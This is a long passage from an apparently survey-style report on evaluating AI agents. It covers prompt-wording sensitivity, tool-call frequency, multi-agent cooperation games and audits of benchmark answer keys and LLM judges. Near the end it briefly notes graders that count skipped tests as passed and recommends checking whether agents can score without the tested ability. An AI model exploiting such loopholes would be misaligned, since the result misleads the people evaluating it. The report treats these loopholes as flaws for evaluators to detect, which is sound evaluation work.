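In an invented example, Model A is right 98% of the time when it calls the tool and 50% of the time when it does not. Model B calls the tool in every episode and is right 90% of the time.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
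|---|---|---|
| Model A's share of episodes with a call | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Model A's accuracy | 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.956 | 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.48 = 0.788 |
| Model B's accuracy | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| A minus B | +0.056 | −0.112 |

The spread is 0.168 and the ranking reverses, although neither model became better or worse at using the tool's answer. Model B's accuracy is the same under each wording, but its rank still changes because Model A's accuracy does.

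The real results on molecules follow this pattern closely. Under every wording, models were right in 97% to 100% of the episodes in which they called a tool, so their accuracy rose and fell with how often they called one. Call frequency accounted for about 94% of the variation in the differences between models on molecules, 75% on graphs and 57% on music, but only 6% to 7% on tables and mathematics. The tools for tables and mathematics return intermediate values, such as a row of a table, that the model still has to combine, so it can fail in more ways after a call.

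The formula is true of any set of results, so a good fit does not prove that missed calls cause the spread. The questions on which models skip the tool may also differ from those on which they use it. A further experiment gives better evidence. Three models called tools as before, but some of the returned reports were replaced with wrong ones. The models' call frequencies varied with wording just as much, but the number of comparisons in which tools widened the spread fell from 10 of 12 to 8, 6 and 0 as the share of wrong reports rose to 10%, 30% and 50%. (There are 12 comparisons because three pairs of models each read the molecules in four notations.) This fits the explanation, which predicts that missing a call matters less when the call is less useful.

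#### Changes that removed the effect

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried to make the models call tools more consistently on the molecule questions. The table shows the range of each model's call frequency across the five wordings. The last column counts the comparisons in which the spread was wider than when the models answered without tools.

| Change | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Wider spread |
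|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 10 of 12 |
| Four times the token budget | 0.41 | 0.25 | Not run | 4 of 4 |
| Remove the request for a bare letter | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 7 of 12 |
| Third tool description | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 9 of 12 |
| Refuse the first answer given without a call | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 1 of 12 |
| Second tool description | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0 of 12 |

One rewrite of the tool description removed the detected effect, but another did almost nothing. The other change that worked was switching to the native interface, in which a model calls tools through the structured format its developer built for them. With this interface, all three models in a separate group (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B) called a tool under every wording, and comparisons with a wider spread fell from 10 of 12 to none.

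The native interface was less effective elsewhere. It reduced the count from 4 to 1 of 9 on graphs and from 6 to 4 of 9 on tables. In mathematics, the count rose from 0 to 2 of 3, and Qwen3-8B called a tool in 24% to 84% of episodes, depending on the wording, so a developer cannot assume that switching to the native interface solves the problem.

The wordings were also not quite equivalent once tools were available. "Respond with only the option letter" is harmless when a model only has to answer a question, but read literally it forbids a tool call. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model tested separately, called a tool in at most 3% of episodes under that wording and at least 61% under the others. When the researchers removed the request for a bare letter, it called a tool every time, so the problem for that model was a conflict between two instructions. Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 continued to vary after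 the change, so conflicting instructions do not explain all of the variation.

Changing the wording had only a modest practical effect on choosing a model. With tools, 4 of the 15 pairs of models reversed their order on molecules, 4 on music and 2 on mathematics; without tools, none did. But the models that swapped places were usually close, so someone who picked the best model under one wording and then used it under the other four would have lost an average of 0.03 in accuracy on music and less than 0.01 elsewhere. The results are also weak evidence about untested wordings. When the researchers treated their five wordings as a random sample of possible ones, the widening effect of tools remained clear in only 6 of the 37 molecule comparisons where they had found it.

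Many agents search their persistent memory with a tool. Prompt wording could similarly affect how often they search, and a memory test would then count a fact as forgotten when the agent had never looked for it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not test memory tools, but a researcher could copy their design by logging memory searches under each wording and comparing the results with those from prompts that already contain the stored fact.

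### When a new prompt looks like a better model

In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B on multi-turn tasks from the tool-calling benchmark BFCL. The model scored 22.7% with the benchmark's default system prompt and 37.2% with an edited one. After they trained it with reinforcement learning, it scored 39.4%. The trained model's score was 16.7 points above the default baseline, but editing the prompt alone raised the untrained model's score by 14.5 points.

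The edited prompt gives the model four new instructions, so it is not a wording variant. The model must stop and summarise once it has finished, check each tool's required fields, break complex requests into steps, and learn from error messages and try again. To rule out an effect of length, Liu and colleagues also tried the default prompt written out twice. The doubled prompt scored 23.6%, compared with 22.9% for a single copy in the same set of runs. A prompt with only two of the four new instructions scored 36.0%, and one with all four scored 37.5%.

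They conclude that the content of the prompt made the difference. Their case against length as the explanation is convincing, but the printed prompts also differ in format. The default prompt specifies calls in a bracketed list and forbids any other text, while the edited version specifies structured objects inside tags and allows a written summary. Some of the gain may come from the new format or from allowing the summary. Either way, the score with the default prompt understated what the model could do, so a fair test of a training method has to give the untrained model the better prompt as well.

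Another experiment comes closer to testing wording alone, because the information stays the same. The harness can present earlier turns as separate messages in the model's own chat format, or paste the whole history into one user message. Three Qwen models scored about 6 to 8 points higher with separate messages. Changing only the random seed moved scores by up to about 3 points, so the difference is probably real. Few benchmark reports specify the format.

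### When rankings change with the instructions

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tests what a model does when a tool contradicts what it learned in training. For example, a model correctly named Harry Morgan as the actor who played Colonel Potter in *M\*A\*S\*H*, but answered McLean Stevenson when a tool returned that name. Each model answers the benchmark's 542 questions with three wordings of the instructions, while the questions and the tools' replies stay the same.

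A main measure is how often a model keeps its correct answer when the tool is wrong. Four of the models had instruction training.

| Model | Correct answers kept, reference wording | Average over three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.9% | 6.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3% | 17.1% |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 4.8% | 9.2% |

Qwen ranks first of the four models with the reference wording but last when results are averaged across wordings. For a single model, the rate varied by 7 to 15 percentage points between wordings, which is as large as most of the differences between models. Varlamov and colleagues therefore do not rank the models. Their conclusion that all four usually give in to a wrong tool holds under every wording.

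The reversal is weaker evidence of a wording effect than it seems. The measure covers only questions that a model answered correctly without the tool, and the researchers also reworded the instruction for answering without it, so each wording selects a somewhat different set of questions. Qwen's 11.9% is eight of the 67 questions left under the reference wording, and three or four questions could change the order at the top of the table. It is right not to rank the models, whether wording or chance caused the reversal.

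Wording also affected which training methods appeared to work. Varlamov and colleagues tried two methods on each of the four models and counted a success if the model kept more correct answers without becoming less willing to follow a correct tool. Four of the eight combinations of method and model succeeded when results were averaged over the wordings, but only one succeeded under every wording.

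In another experiment, the researchers removed a sentence telling the model that it could not call the tool again. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then followed correct tools 9.3 points less often, but it kept correct answers about as often as before. On an earlier version of the benchmark, the same edit had seemed to change how often the model kept correct answers by about 25 points. That effect disappeared when the researchers rebuilt the questions, so an estimate of wording sensitivity can depend on the choice of questions.

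### Evidence that sensitivity is low

In some tests, prompt wording has little effect. *PentestEval*, a benchmark of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into computer systems), and NVIDIA's report on its open model Nemotron 3 Nano both describe low sensitivity to wording. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite a simulated benchmark by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which paraphrased requests were among the disturbances that tool-using agents handled best.

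These findings are compatible with the others because models differ in how much wording affects them. In the Qwen3 family, the 4B and 8B models changed how often they called tools from one wording to another, while the models with at least 14 billion parameters called them under almost every wording. Larger models are not always more stable, since Qwen2.5-72B, from the previous generation, varied more than any other model in the study. As the invented example of missed calls shows, a stable model can still move up or down a ranking when its competitors are unstable.

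A stronger objection is that strict scoring creates some of the apparent sensitivity. If a scoring program accepts only "B", a prompt that leads the model to write "The answer is probably B" will seem to make it less accurate. Hua and colleagues (2025), whose work Modrzejewski and Radzikowski describe, found that crude methods of extracting answers cause much of the reported sensitivity. When a language model judged the answers instead, rankings agreed across prompt templates.

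Other results partly support this. Many multiple-choice tests score whichever option letter has the highest probability as the model's first word, rather than the answer it writes. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead read the letter after an explicit "ANSWER:" line on the graph questions, the median spread across wordings fell from 0.25 to 0.05. In an early trial of MemToC, changing only the scoring method changed the rate at which one model appeared to follow wrong tools from 47% to 6%, because the stricter method penalised long answers.

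But scoring cannot be the whole explanation. On the molecule and music questions, reading the answer in a different place changed almost nothing. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had predicted that badly formatted answers would account for the spread that remained with tools, but the results contradicted this. An agent that never called the tool and so has the wrong number would also still be wrong under a more lenient judge. Where a program compares databases, as in τ-bench, the style of the agent's answer matters little, except in the part of the score that checks its messages for required information.

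### What would settle the disagreement

The studies differ in their models, tasks, wordings and scoring methods all at once. To find out which matters, a researcher could start with one set of agents and tasks and change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring | Mark the same outputs again with a more tolerant method | The spread shrinks without any new runs |
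| Missed tool calls | Put the tool's report in the prompt | The spread shrinks, and call frequency differed between wordings before the change |
| Variants that are not equivalent | Drop the variants that independent readers interpret differently | The spread shrinks for the variants that remain |
| Older or weaker models | Run old and new models on the same variants | The newer models have smaller ranges |
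| Chance | Repeat a single wording as many times as there are variants | Repeats of one wording differ as much as the variants do |

More than one of these causes can affect a result, and the mix probably depends on the task. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested scoring and tool calls on the same questions and found that scoring mattered most for graph questions answered without tools, while tool calls mattered most for questions about molecules. But their models are small by current standards, and their episodes last at most six tool calls. Rabanser and colleagues tested much stronger agents on longer tasks, but their robustness score combines all the causes in one number. Running the experiments in the table on agents this strong would show whether the remaining sensitivity comes from the agents or from the tests.

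## Measuring wording effects when agents interact

When an agent works alone, new wording in its prompt can change only what that agent does. When agents interact, the next agent reads what the first one did and may act differently, even though its own prompt is the same. The first agent then reads that response, so the effect of a few words can grow or shrink over a run.

### How feedback changes the size of an effect

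Suppose two agents each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperated and 20% of the time after its partner defected. A new wording raises both rates by 10 percentage points, to 90% and 30%. The long-run results depend on which agents receive the new wording and which partners they have.

| Who has the new wording | Agent 1's partner | Agent 1 cooperates | Partner cooperates |
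|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Agent 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Agent 1 | A program that cooperates at random half the time | 60% | 50% |
| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | 66% | 59% |
| Both agents | Agent 2 | 75% | 75% |

In the last row, each agent cooperates at a rate p that satisfies p = 0.3 + 0.6p, so p = 0.75. A 10-point change in each agent's choices produces a 25-point change in the outcome.

Feedback can also shrink the effect of a wording change. If the agents tend to do the opposite of what their partner did, cooperating 20% of the time after cooperation and 80% after defection, the same 10-point change in both agents raises cooperation by only about 6 points. An effect can disappear entirely if the agents never reach situations where the two wordings lead to different choices.

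An agent's own earlier moves can also feed back into its later ones. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, found that all five models they tested followed their own previous move more closely than their partner's. An agent that defects once may keep defecting regardless of what its partner does, so a wording effect that grows over a run does not prove that the agents influenced each other.

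### One persona in three formats

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures wording effects with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none. Defecting always scores more within a round, but over the whole game two players who always cooperate get 30 points each, while two who always defect get 10 each.

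Each model played against a copy of itself, 30 times per condition. Both copies received the same persona, a short description of the character to play. Ye and colleagues wrote the persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table.

| Content | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "You are a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" | "Maximize your long-term payoff" |
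| Opponent | "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns" | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" |
| Strategy | "adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage" |
| Style | "while staying competitive" | "Stay strategic and competitive" |

The table format repeats the list's four lines word for word and puts a label such as "Goal" or "Style" in front of each.

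GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose persona and 23.0% with the list persona, a drop of 75.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3). Although both personas include an instruction to maximise payoff, agents with the list earned 1.48 points less per round than agents with the prose. With the table, cooperation was about 97%.

Layout seems to affect GPT-5.2's cooperation. The list and the prose arguably differ in content too, because the list makes staying competitive a separate instruction and the prose mentions it only in passing. But the table contains the same instruction and hardly changed GPT-5.2's cooperation, so the instruction alone cannot explain the drop with the list. The list lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation by 35.7 points and the table by 36.0, as one would expect if the changed words mattered and the layout did not. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation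 fell by 77.7 points with the list and 14.3 with the table, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell by 1.3 and 7.7.

Ye and colleagues also varied the description of the game and the layout of the history, with smaller effects. Describing defection as exploiting the other person raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points over the standard description. Cooperation under the standard description was therefore at most 80.7%, but it was 98.2% with the same prose persona in the persona experiment. The two experiments use different wording to introduce the game, which may explain the gap of at least 17 points.

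### Model partners and fixed partners

To find out what interaction adds, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one, called Tit-for-Tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. For each program they took the size of the change in cooperation between two formats, ignoring its direction, and averaged the four sizes to get S_fixed. S_LLM is the size of the change when two copies of the model play each other. The gap is

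A = S_LLM − S_fixed.

For GPT-5.2 with the list instead of prose, the gap was A = 0.752 − 0.271 = 0.481. Ye and colleagues call a positive gap amplification, meaning that the effect was larger between two model agents.

| Model | List: fixed partners | List: two agents | Gap | Table: fixed partners | Table: two agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.752 | +0.481 | 0.589 | 0.012 | −0.578 |
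| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.777 | +0.462 | 0.429 | 0.143 | −0.286 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.070 | 0.357 | +0.287 | 0.074 | 0.360 | +0.286 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.101 | 0.013 | −0.088 | 0.055 | 0.077 | +0.022 |

(Both formats are compared with prose. The last gap is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.)

With the list, interaction increased the effect for three models and reduced it for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed direction with the table, so amplification is not a fixed trait of a model. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only with fixed partners would have worried more about the table than the list, overestimating the table's effect during interaction and underestimating the list's. Perhaps two agents that start by cooperating never face the provocations to which the prose and table personas respond differently.

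However, the gap reflects more than feedback. Both players' personas change in the two-agent games, while only one changes against a program. In the invented example above, this accounts for part of the difference between 10 points and 25. The prompts also differ, telling the agent either that its opponent follows a fixed policy or, when it plays a copy, that the other agent is "another model-driven player with the same prompt framing". An agent might cooperate with a copy before any interaction because it expects a near-copy of itself to make the same choice.

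Neither problem affects the 75-point drop, since both of those conditions use the same two-agent prompt, but a third problem could. The software records a defection if it can't read an agent's reply after one retry, so a format that produced more unreadable replies would appear to reduce cooperation. Han and colleagues use a similar rule but require that it be used for no more than 2% of moves in each collection run.

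#### A network of 100 agents

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation post, reply and repost for 15 rounds. When the personas were rewritten from bullets to prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, so a test that counted only types of action would have found almost no effect. But the agents chose to respond to the same agent only 55.1% of the time. They also responded to agents with other opinions 5.15 points more often, and the network became less divided by opinion.

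Claude Haiku 4.5 also chose the same person to answer in the bullet and prose formats only 59.3% of the time, yet a main measure of division barely changed. Many individual changes can therefore cancel out in the group. These agreement rates need a baseline from two runs with identical wording, because chance can also change whom an agent answers. The formats also differ in content, because the bullets give each opinion as a number from −2 to 2, with a key, while the prose states it in words.

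### The audit card

In an earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the same researchers argued that a claim from a simulation should be no stronger than the checks behind it. Their later study turns this into an audit card with five steps:

1. State the claim and what would count as preserving it.
2. List the choices that could affect it, and decide which have a real counterpart in the situation being modelled.
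3. Register the variants, models and number of runs before looking at results.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect.
5. Call the claim robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive.

The second step determines how to interpret a large effect. Real social networks differ in who knows whom, so a result that depends on this holds only for some networks. The layout of a persona doesn't correspond to anything in a real network, so Ye and colleagues classify the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably as sensitive to implementation. They leave the claim that the network forms echo chambers inconclusive because they had not specified how much division would count as an echo chamber.

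The card is also useful for team evaluations, but its second step leaves room for judgment. Ye and colleagues treat the game's description as a real condition and the persona's layout as an artefact, although both are text in a prompt. A researcher who chooses between these labels after seeing the results can present an unwelcome effect as just a limit on scope, so the registration should include the label.

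### Studies that found little effect

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open-weight models in six games about sharing resources and effort. They scored play from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the outcome when players act in their own interest. Replacing a formal prompt with a conversational one changed the score by 0.007, with an interval from about 0 to 0.014, across 25,925 simulations. They conclude that surface wording has no credible effect.

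This is good evidence that the average effect is small, but the analysis estimates a single effect for all models and games. If the new wording raised the scores of half the models by 0.2 and lowered the others by 0.2, the estimate would be zero. In one game, the formal prompt also gives the group size as eight while the conversational one gives it as five, apparently by mistake. If the agents received these prompts as printed, a token contributed to the group's pool returned 2/8 = 0.25 to its owner under the formal wording and 2/5 = 0.40 under the conversational one.

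In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents decide over 15 rounds how much of their 20 tokens to give to a shared project. To test the effect of wording, they rewrote the technical instructions as a story about a community project. Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.8 tokens on average with the story and 18.7 with the technical instructions. For o1-mini, the share of decisions to give five tokens or fewer fell from 69.3% to 45.7% with the story. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the core behaviour stayed the same, since o1-mini was still far less cooperative than Llama.

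The comparison between the two models still holds after the rewording, but the fall of almost 24 points is substantial. It is also unreliable, because each model was run only once with the story. The story includes a suggestion that agents think about what is best for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success", a hint deliberately left out of the original prompts. The fall could therefore come from the new wording, the added hint or chance.

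These studies conflict with Ye and colleagues less than they seem to. Both mainly changed how the prompt describes the game, and in most of Ye and colleagues' tests that description also had a smaller effect than the persona. Their persona may also be unusually sensitive to wording because it combines maximising long-term payoff, which favours cooperation, with exploiting the opponent, which favours defection. A slight change in emphasis could change which goal the agent follows. Testing a persona without that conflict in the same three formats would show whether the conflict matters.

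### Payoff scale and prompt language

Han and colleagues multiplied every penalty in a prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000 across games. In standard game theory this should have no effect, because it only changes the units, like stating a price in cents instead of dollars. They ran 10,000 ten-round games with five models, in five languages.

| Model | Lowest cooperation | Highest cooperation | Range |
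|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| All five together | Not given | Not given | 15.4 |

The range for all five models together is smaller than the range for three of the individual models, because the models' curves often move in opposite directions. Such cancellation could hide wording effects in the pooled estimate by Kumar and colleagues.

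The scale also changed the effect of the persona. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative. The result of a wording check at one scale may therefore not hold at another.

The scale effect differed between languages by a factor of about two within every model, but language may not be the cause. The Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward, so an agent that takes them literally might seek the highest number. The other prompts tell the agent to minimise its penalty. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five prompts as five different stimuli. The effects of scale within one language remain valid because the wording stays the same. To isolate the effect of language, a researcher would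 have to correct the two templates and rerun them.

### A procedure for teams

The weaknesses of these studies suggest how to test a team.

1. **Check the wordings.** Use variants that independent readers consider equivalent, and decide beforehand how large a change would overturn the claim.
2. **Use fixed partners as a control.** Include one that ignores the agent's moves and one that responds to them. Describe the partner in the same words as in the team condition.
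3. **Reword one agent, then all of them.** Run the team with the original wording, with each role reworded in turn, and with every role reworded. For five roles this makes seven conditions, or 210 runs at 30 runs each.
4. **Compare the effect round by round.** In the first round of a simultaneous game no agent has seen a move, so any difference comes from the prompts or from chance. Only later differences can come from feedback.
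5. **Count each run once.** Thirty ten-round games between two agents contain 600 decisions, but one early defection may determine most of a game. Han and colleagues therefore resample whole games, keeping both players and all ten rounds together, when they calculate uncertainty.
6. **Report each model separately**, with the share of unreadable replies under each wording.

The third step separates effects that Ye and colleagues' design combines. If giving one agent the new wording also changes its partner's behaviour, the effect has spread. If the team's behaviour changes only when all the agents have the new wording, testing one agent at a time will miss the effect.

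### From games to work

Games are a quick way to find prompts that deserve closer testing. Kumar and colleagues report that one pass through their six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run in which a team with a shared budget analysed data and wrote a scientific report. They also tested whether behaviour in the games predicts report quality. In one game, players draw on a common pool to improve their own contribution, and heavy use leaves less for everyone. Models that took more from the pool wrote less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports, even after the researchers adjusted for model size and benchmark scores.

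The other games gave mixed results. In a game where the lowest effort in the group limits everyone's reward, models that chose higher effort wrote more accurate but less complete reports. These results are associations across 41 models, so they do not show that making a model more cooperative would improve its work.

A prompt that changes how agents play a game can have little effect on their scientific work. Asking agents to reason about what other players think moved play towards the best outcome for the group by 0.035, five times the estimated effect of rewording. In the scientific work, the same kind of prompt raised completeness by 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1 and had no detectable effect on accuracy or quality.

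There are good reasons to expect such differences. A player in the prisoner's dilemma has two possible moves and cannot send messages, whereas ALEM's agents must also agree on a place and a time. Cooperation alone also doesn't measure success, since an agent that defects may be following instructions to exploit its opponent. In the shop, by contrast, each return or exchange has a correct end state. A researcher could reword the returns agent's role instructions, then both agents' instructions, and compare the final databases. By exchanging messages, the agents might correct a misunderstanding before it affects the order, or they might pass it on.

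## Checking the answer key, the judge and the test environment

Changing the wording, memory design or team design often moves a score by only a few points. Errors in the answer key, the judge or the test environment can move it as much, so a researcher should check for them before interpreting a small difference. A sensible order is to read a sample of the answer key, give the judge some answers that are plainly right or wrong, mark the same answers twice, try a second judge, and then look for ways an agent could score without the ability being tested. The key comes first because even a perfect judge will reject correct answers if the key is wrong.

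### Reading a sample of the answer key

*We audited LoCoMo* (Penfield Labs, 2026) checked the answer key of LoCoMo, the recall test built on long chats between two people, and found 99 errors in 1,540 questions (6.4%). One answer in the key is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker only calls the car "this beauty". The model name appears only in a search term for a stock photo, which no memory system receives. Elsewhere, someone says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, but the key gives a Sunday. In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

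Penfield Labs concludes that a perfect system would score about 93.6% on LoCoMo. Penfield has an interest in the subject because it works on a memory project of its own, but it published all 99 errors it found so that others can check them. Spencer notes that an open issue in LoCoMo's repository supports the audit.

Action tests need the same check. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because of errors. When the expected database is wrong, an agent that follows the policy fails, and an agent whose mistake matches the error in that database passes.

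A sample is often enough to show whether an answer key has a serious problem. At LoCoMo's error rate, 50 randomly chosen questions would contain about three errors, and the chance of finding at least one is 96%. *SALUS* (2026) describes a larger sample from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. Of 200 random tasks, 68 (34%) were wrong, which suggests an error rate of roughly 28% to 41% across all 1,534 tasks. BIRD's developers later revised the benchmark but left 47 of the 68 unchanged.

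Estimating an answer key's error rate requires checking a random sample of its questions. The corrections in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised test of questions about long documents, come from questions that one system answered confidently but was marked wrong on. This method finds errors quickly but leaves the overall error rate unknown.

It can also favour the system whose failures the auditor reads. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026, revised October 2026) examines results on the 500 questions of LongMemEval-S from Archivist, a memory product that Chanhnourack develops. In the first full run, Archivist got 479 answers right with Claude Opus writing them and 476 with Grok 4.6. Chanhnourack then listed eight questionable entries in the answer key, all from questions that Grok had failed. Without those eight questions, Grok leads by 475 to 474, but Chanhnourack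 did not give Opus's failures the same scrutiny.

Stanford AI Lab distinguishes wrong keys from ambiguous questions and from grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". One of Chanhnourack's eight questionable entries has a plainly wrong key, which gives 15 weeks between two events that were 81 days apart. The other seven are ambiguous. In one, the user says in February that they paid $500 to attend a workshop, but the workshop's date is in March. Grok left out the fee and answered $220, while the key includes it and gives $720. A researcher can correct a wrong key, but should drop an ambiguous question or accept both answers.

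### Giving the judge known right and wrong answers

Penfield Labs also tested gpt-4o-mini, the judge that published LoCoMo evaluations use, with the same prompts. For each of the 1,540 questions, the lab generated a deliberately wrong answer that named the right topic but none of the required details. The judge accepted 62.81% of these answers, but it caught about 89% of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date. If the question were which city a friend had moved to, the judge would often accept "somewhere new, for work" but would usually reject "Denver" when the correct answer was "Boston".

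This difference can change a ranking. If a system answers a share c of questions correctly and the judge accepts a share f of its wrong answers, its score is c + f(1 − c). The two systems below are invented, but the acceptance rates come from the audit.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | Vague | 63% | 85% |
| System B | 80% | Specific | 11% | 82% |

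System A scores higher even though it has much less information. It resembles a weak memory system that finds the right conversation but not the fact in it.

If two systems make the same kind of mistake, the judge shrinks the gap between their scores but keeps their order. If all their errors were vague, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 3.7. Penfield Labs therefore goes too far in concluding that score differences below 63% cannot be interpreted.

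Programs that score answers need the same test. LoCoMo's full version has another 446 questions that a system should mostly decline to answer, and for 444 of them the answer key is empty. Tanguturi (2026) found in *ATANT v1.1* that a LoCoMo scoring program distributed with the memory system Mem0 marks every reply to those questions wrong, including a correct refusal. Tanguturi's company has a competing benchmark, but the fault is visible in the code. Testing the program on one correct refusal would have revealed it.

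Other programs give credit too easily. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark built partly from tasks in older ones, leaves out 45 tasks with faulty keys or checks. In 35 of them, all from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, the program that reads the test results counts skipped tests as passed. The paper's audit also found that SWE-bench's program could give a submission full credit without counting any tests.

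A test with too few known answers can also miss a judge's errors. In most of Chanhnourack's full runs, the judge first had to grade 12 answers known to be right and 12 known to be wrong, and it made no mistakes. That is good evidence that the judge was working, but a judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers would still reject all 12 in 28% of these tests (0.9¹²). A better set would be larger and include vague answers, outdated facts, and invented answers to questions that the agent should decline.

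### Marking the same answers again

In Chanhnourack's audit, a program selects up to 16 sessions for each question, a language model called the reader answers from them, and GPT-4o marks the answer. With Claude Opus as the reader, two complete runs scored 479 and 475. When GPT-4o marked the unchanged answers from the first run again, the total fell from 479 to 478 because it withdrew credit from two answers and gave credit to another.

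The judge's instructions also made a small difference. Chanhnourack's version for questions about updated facts contained two sentences that are not in the official version. GPT-4o marked each run's saved answers to these 72 questions three times with each version. For both runs, it accepted 69 answers every time with the modified instructions and 70 every time with the official ones. The difference came from one borderline question, whose mark had also changed in the earlier re-marking.

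A judge can make the same mistake every time, so a second judge from another developer can reveal a bias that repeated marking by the first would miss. Chanhnourack had Claude Sonnet 5.5 mark the first Opus run and a run that used GPT-6.1 Sol as the reader.

| Questions | Opus, marked by GPT-4o | Sol, marked by GPT-4o | Opus, marked by Sonnet 5.5 | Sol, marked by Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
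| 470 that have an answer | 452 | 448 | 449 | 445 |
| 30 the agent should decline | 27 | 26 | 20 | 26 |
| All 500 | 479 | 474 | 469 | 471 |

GPT-4o and Sonnet, the two judges, both put Opus four answers ahead of Sol on the questions that have an answer. Sonnet puts Sol ahead overall only because it rejects more of Opus's replies to the 30 questions that have no answer. Another judge, GLM-5.3, also disagreed with GPT-4o mainly on those 30 questions. In three cases, Opus corrected the question's false premise and then answered the corrected question. GPT-4o counted this as declining to answer, but GLM-5.3 did not.

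The judges apply different rules, so choosing one of them would not settle whether such a reply counts. The researcher has to decide that, put the rule in the judge's instructions, and mark all the answers again. It would also help to have people mark the few disputed answers, which nobody did here. GPT-4o and Sonnet disagreed on 12 of Opus's answers and 7 of Sol's.

### How much the reader contributes

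Chanhnourack also gave the same selected sessions to other readers. The weakest, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, scored 93. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 436, GPT-5.6 Sol 455, Kimi K3 465, GLM-5.3 471, Grok 4.6 476 and Opus 479. The setups also differed in their tools and the extra text in their prompts, so the range of 386 is not due to the models alone. Still, it shows that a recall score is little use for judging a memory system unless the reader stays the same.

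With GPT-6.1 Sol as the reader in both cases, the full Archivist package scored 474 out of 500 and a simple search that returned up to ten sessions scored 454. The simple search had missed some of the evidence for 18 of the 23 questions that only the full package got right. This is reasonable evidence that the package helps on these questions, but the gain may be smaller on new ones because Chanhnourack used all 500 to develop it.

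#### Checking answers that were already right

Developers sometimes add a step in which a model checks each answer and revises it if necessary. Chanhnourack tried this on 12 wrong answers and 58 correct ones. The step corrected three of the wrong answers but made 11 of the correct ones wrong. At those rates, in a run with 476 correct answers, it would correct at most about six answers and make about 90 wrong. A trial on wrong answers alone would have made the step look useful because it couldn't have detected these new errors.

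Even a trial on correct answers can miss harm if the trial is small. Setting Grok to its highest reasoning effort turned none of 60 correct answers wrong, but the two full runs then scored 461 and 465, down from 476 and 474. Chanhnourack estimates that the new setup broke about 3.4% of correct answers. A change that harmful has a 13% chance of breaking none of 60 (0.966⁶⁰). The new setup also gave Grok tools, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the drop.

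### Why top scores are hard to compare

Chanhnourack traced the published LongMemEval scores of five memory systems to what each developer had measured.

| System | Published score | Correct answers out of 500 | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 95.6% | 478 | Does not state whether it used the original or the cleaned data |
| Mastra | 94.87% | 468 | Averages the question types |
| OMEGA | 95.4% | 466 | Averages the question types; GPT-4.1 is the judge |
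| agentmemory V4 | 96.2% | 481 | The input contains only the sessions with the evidence |
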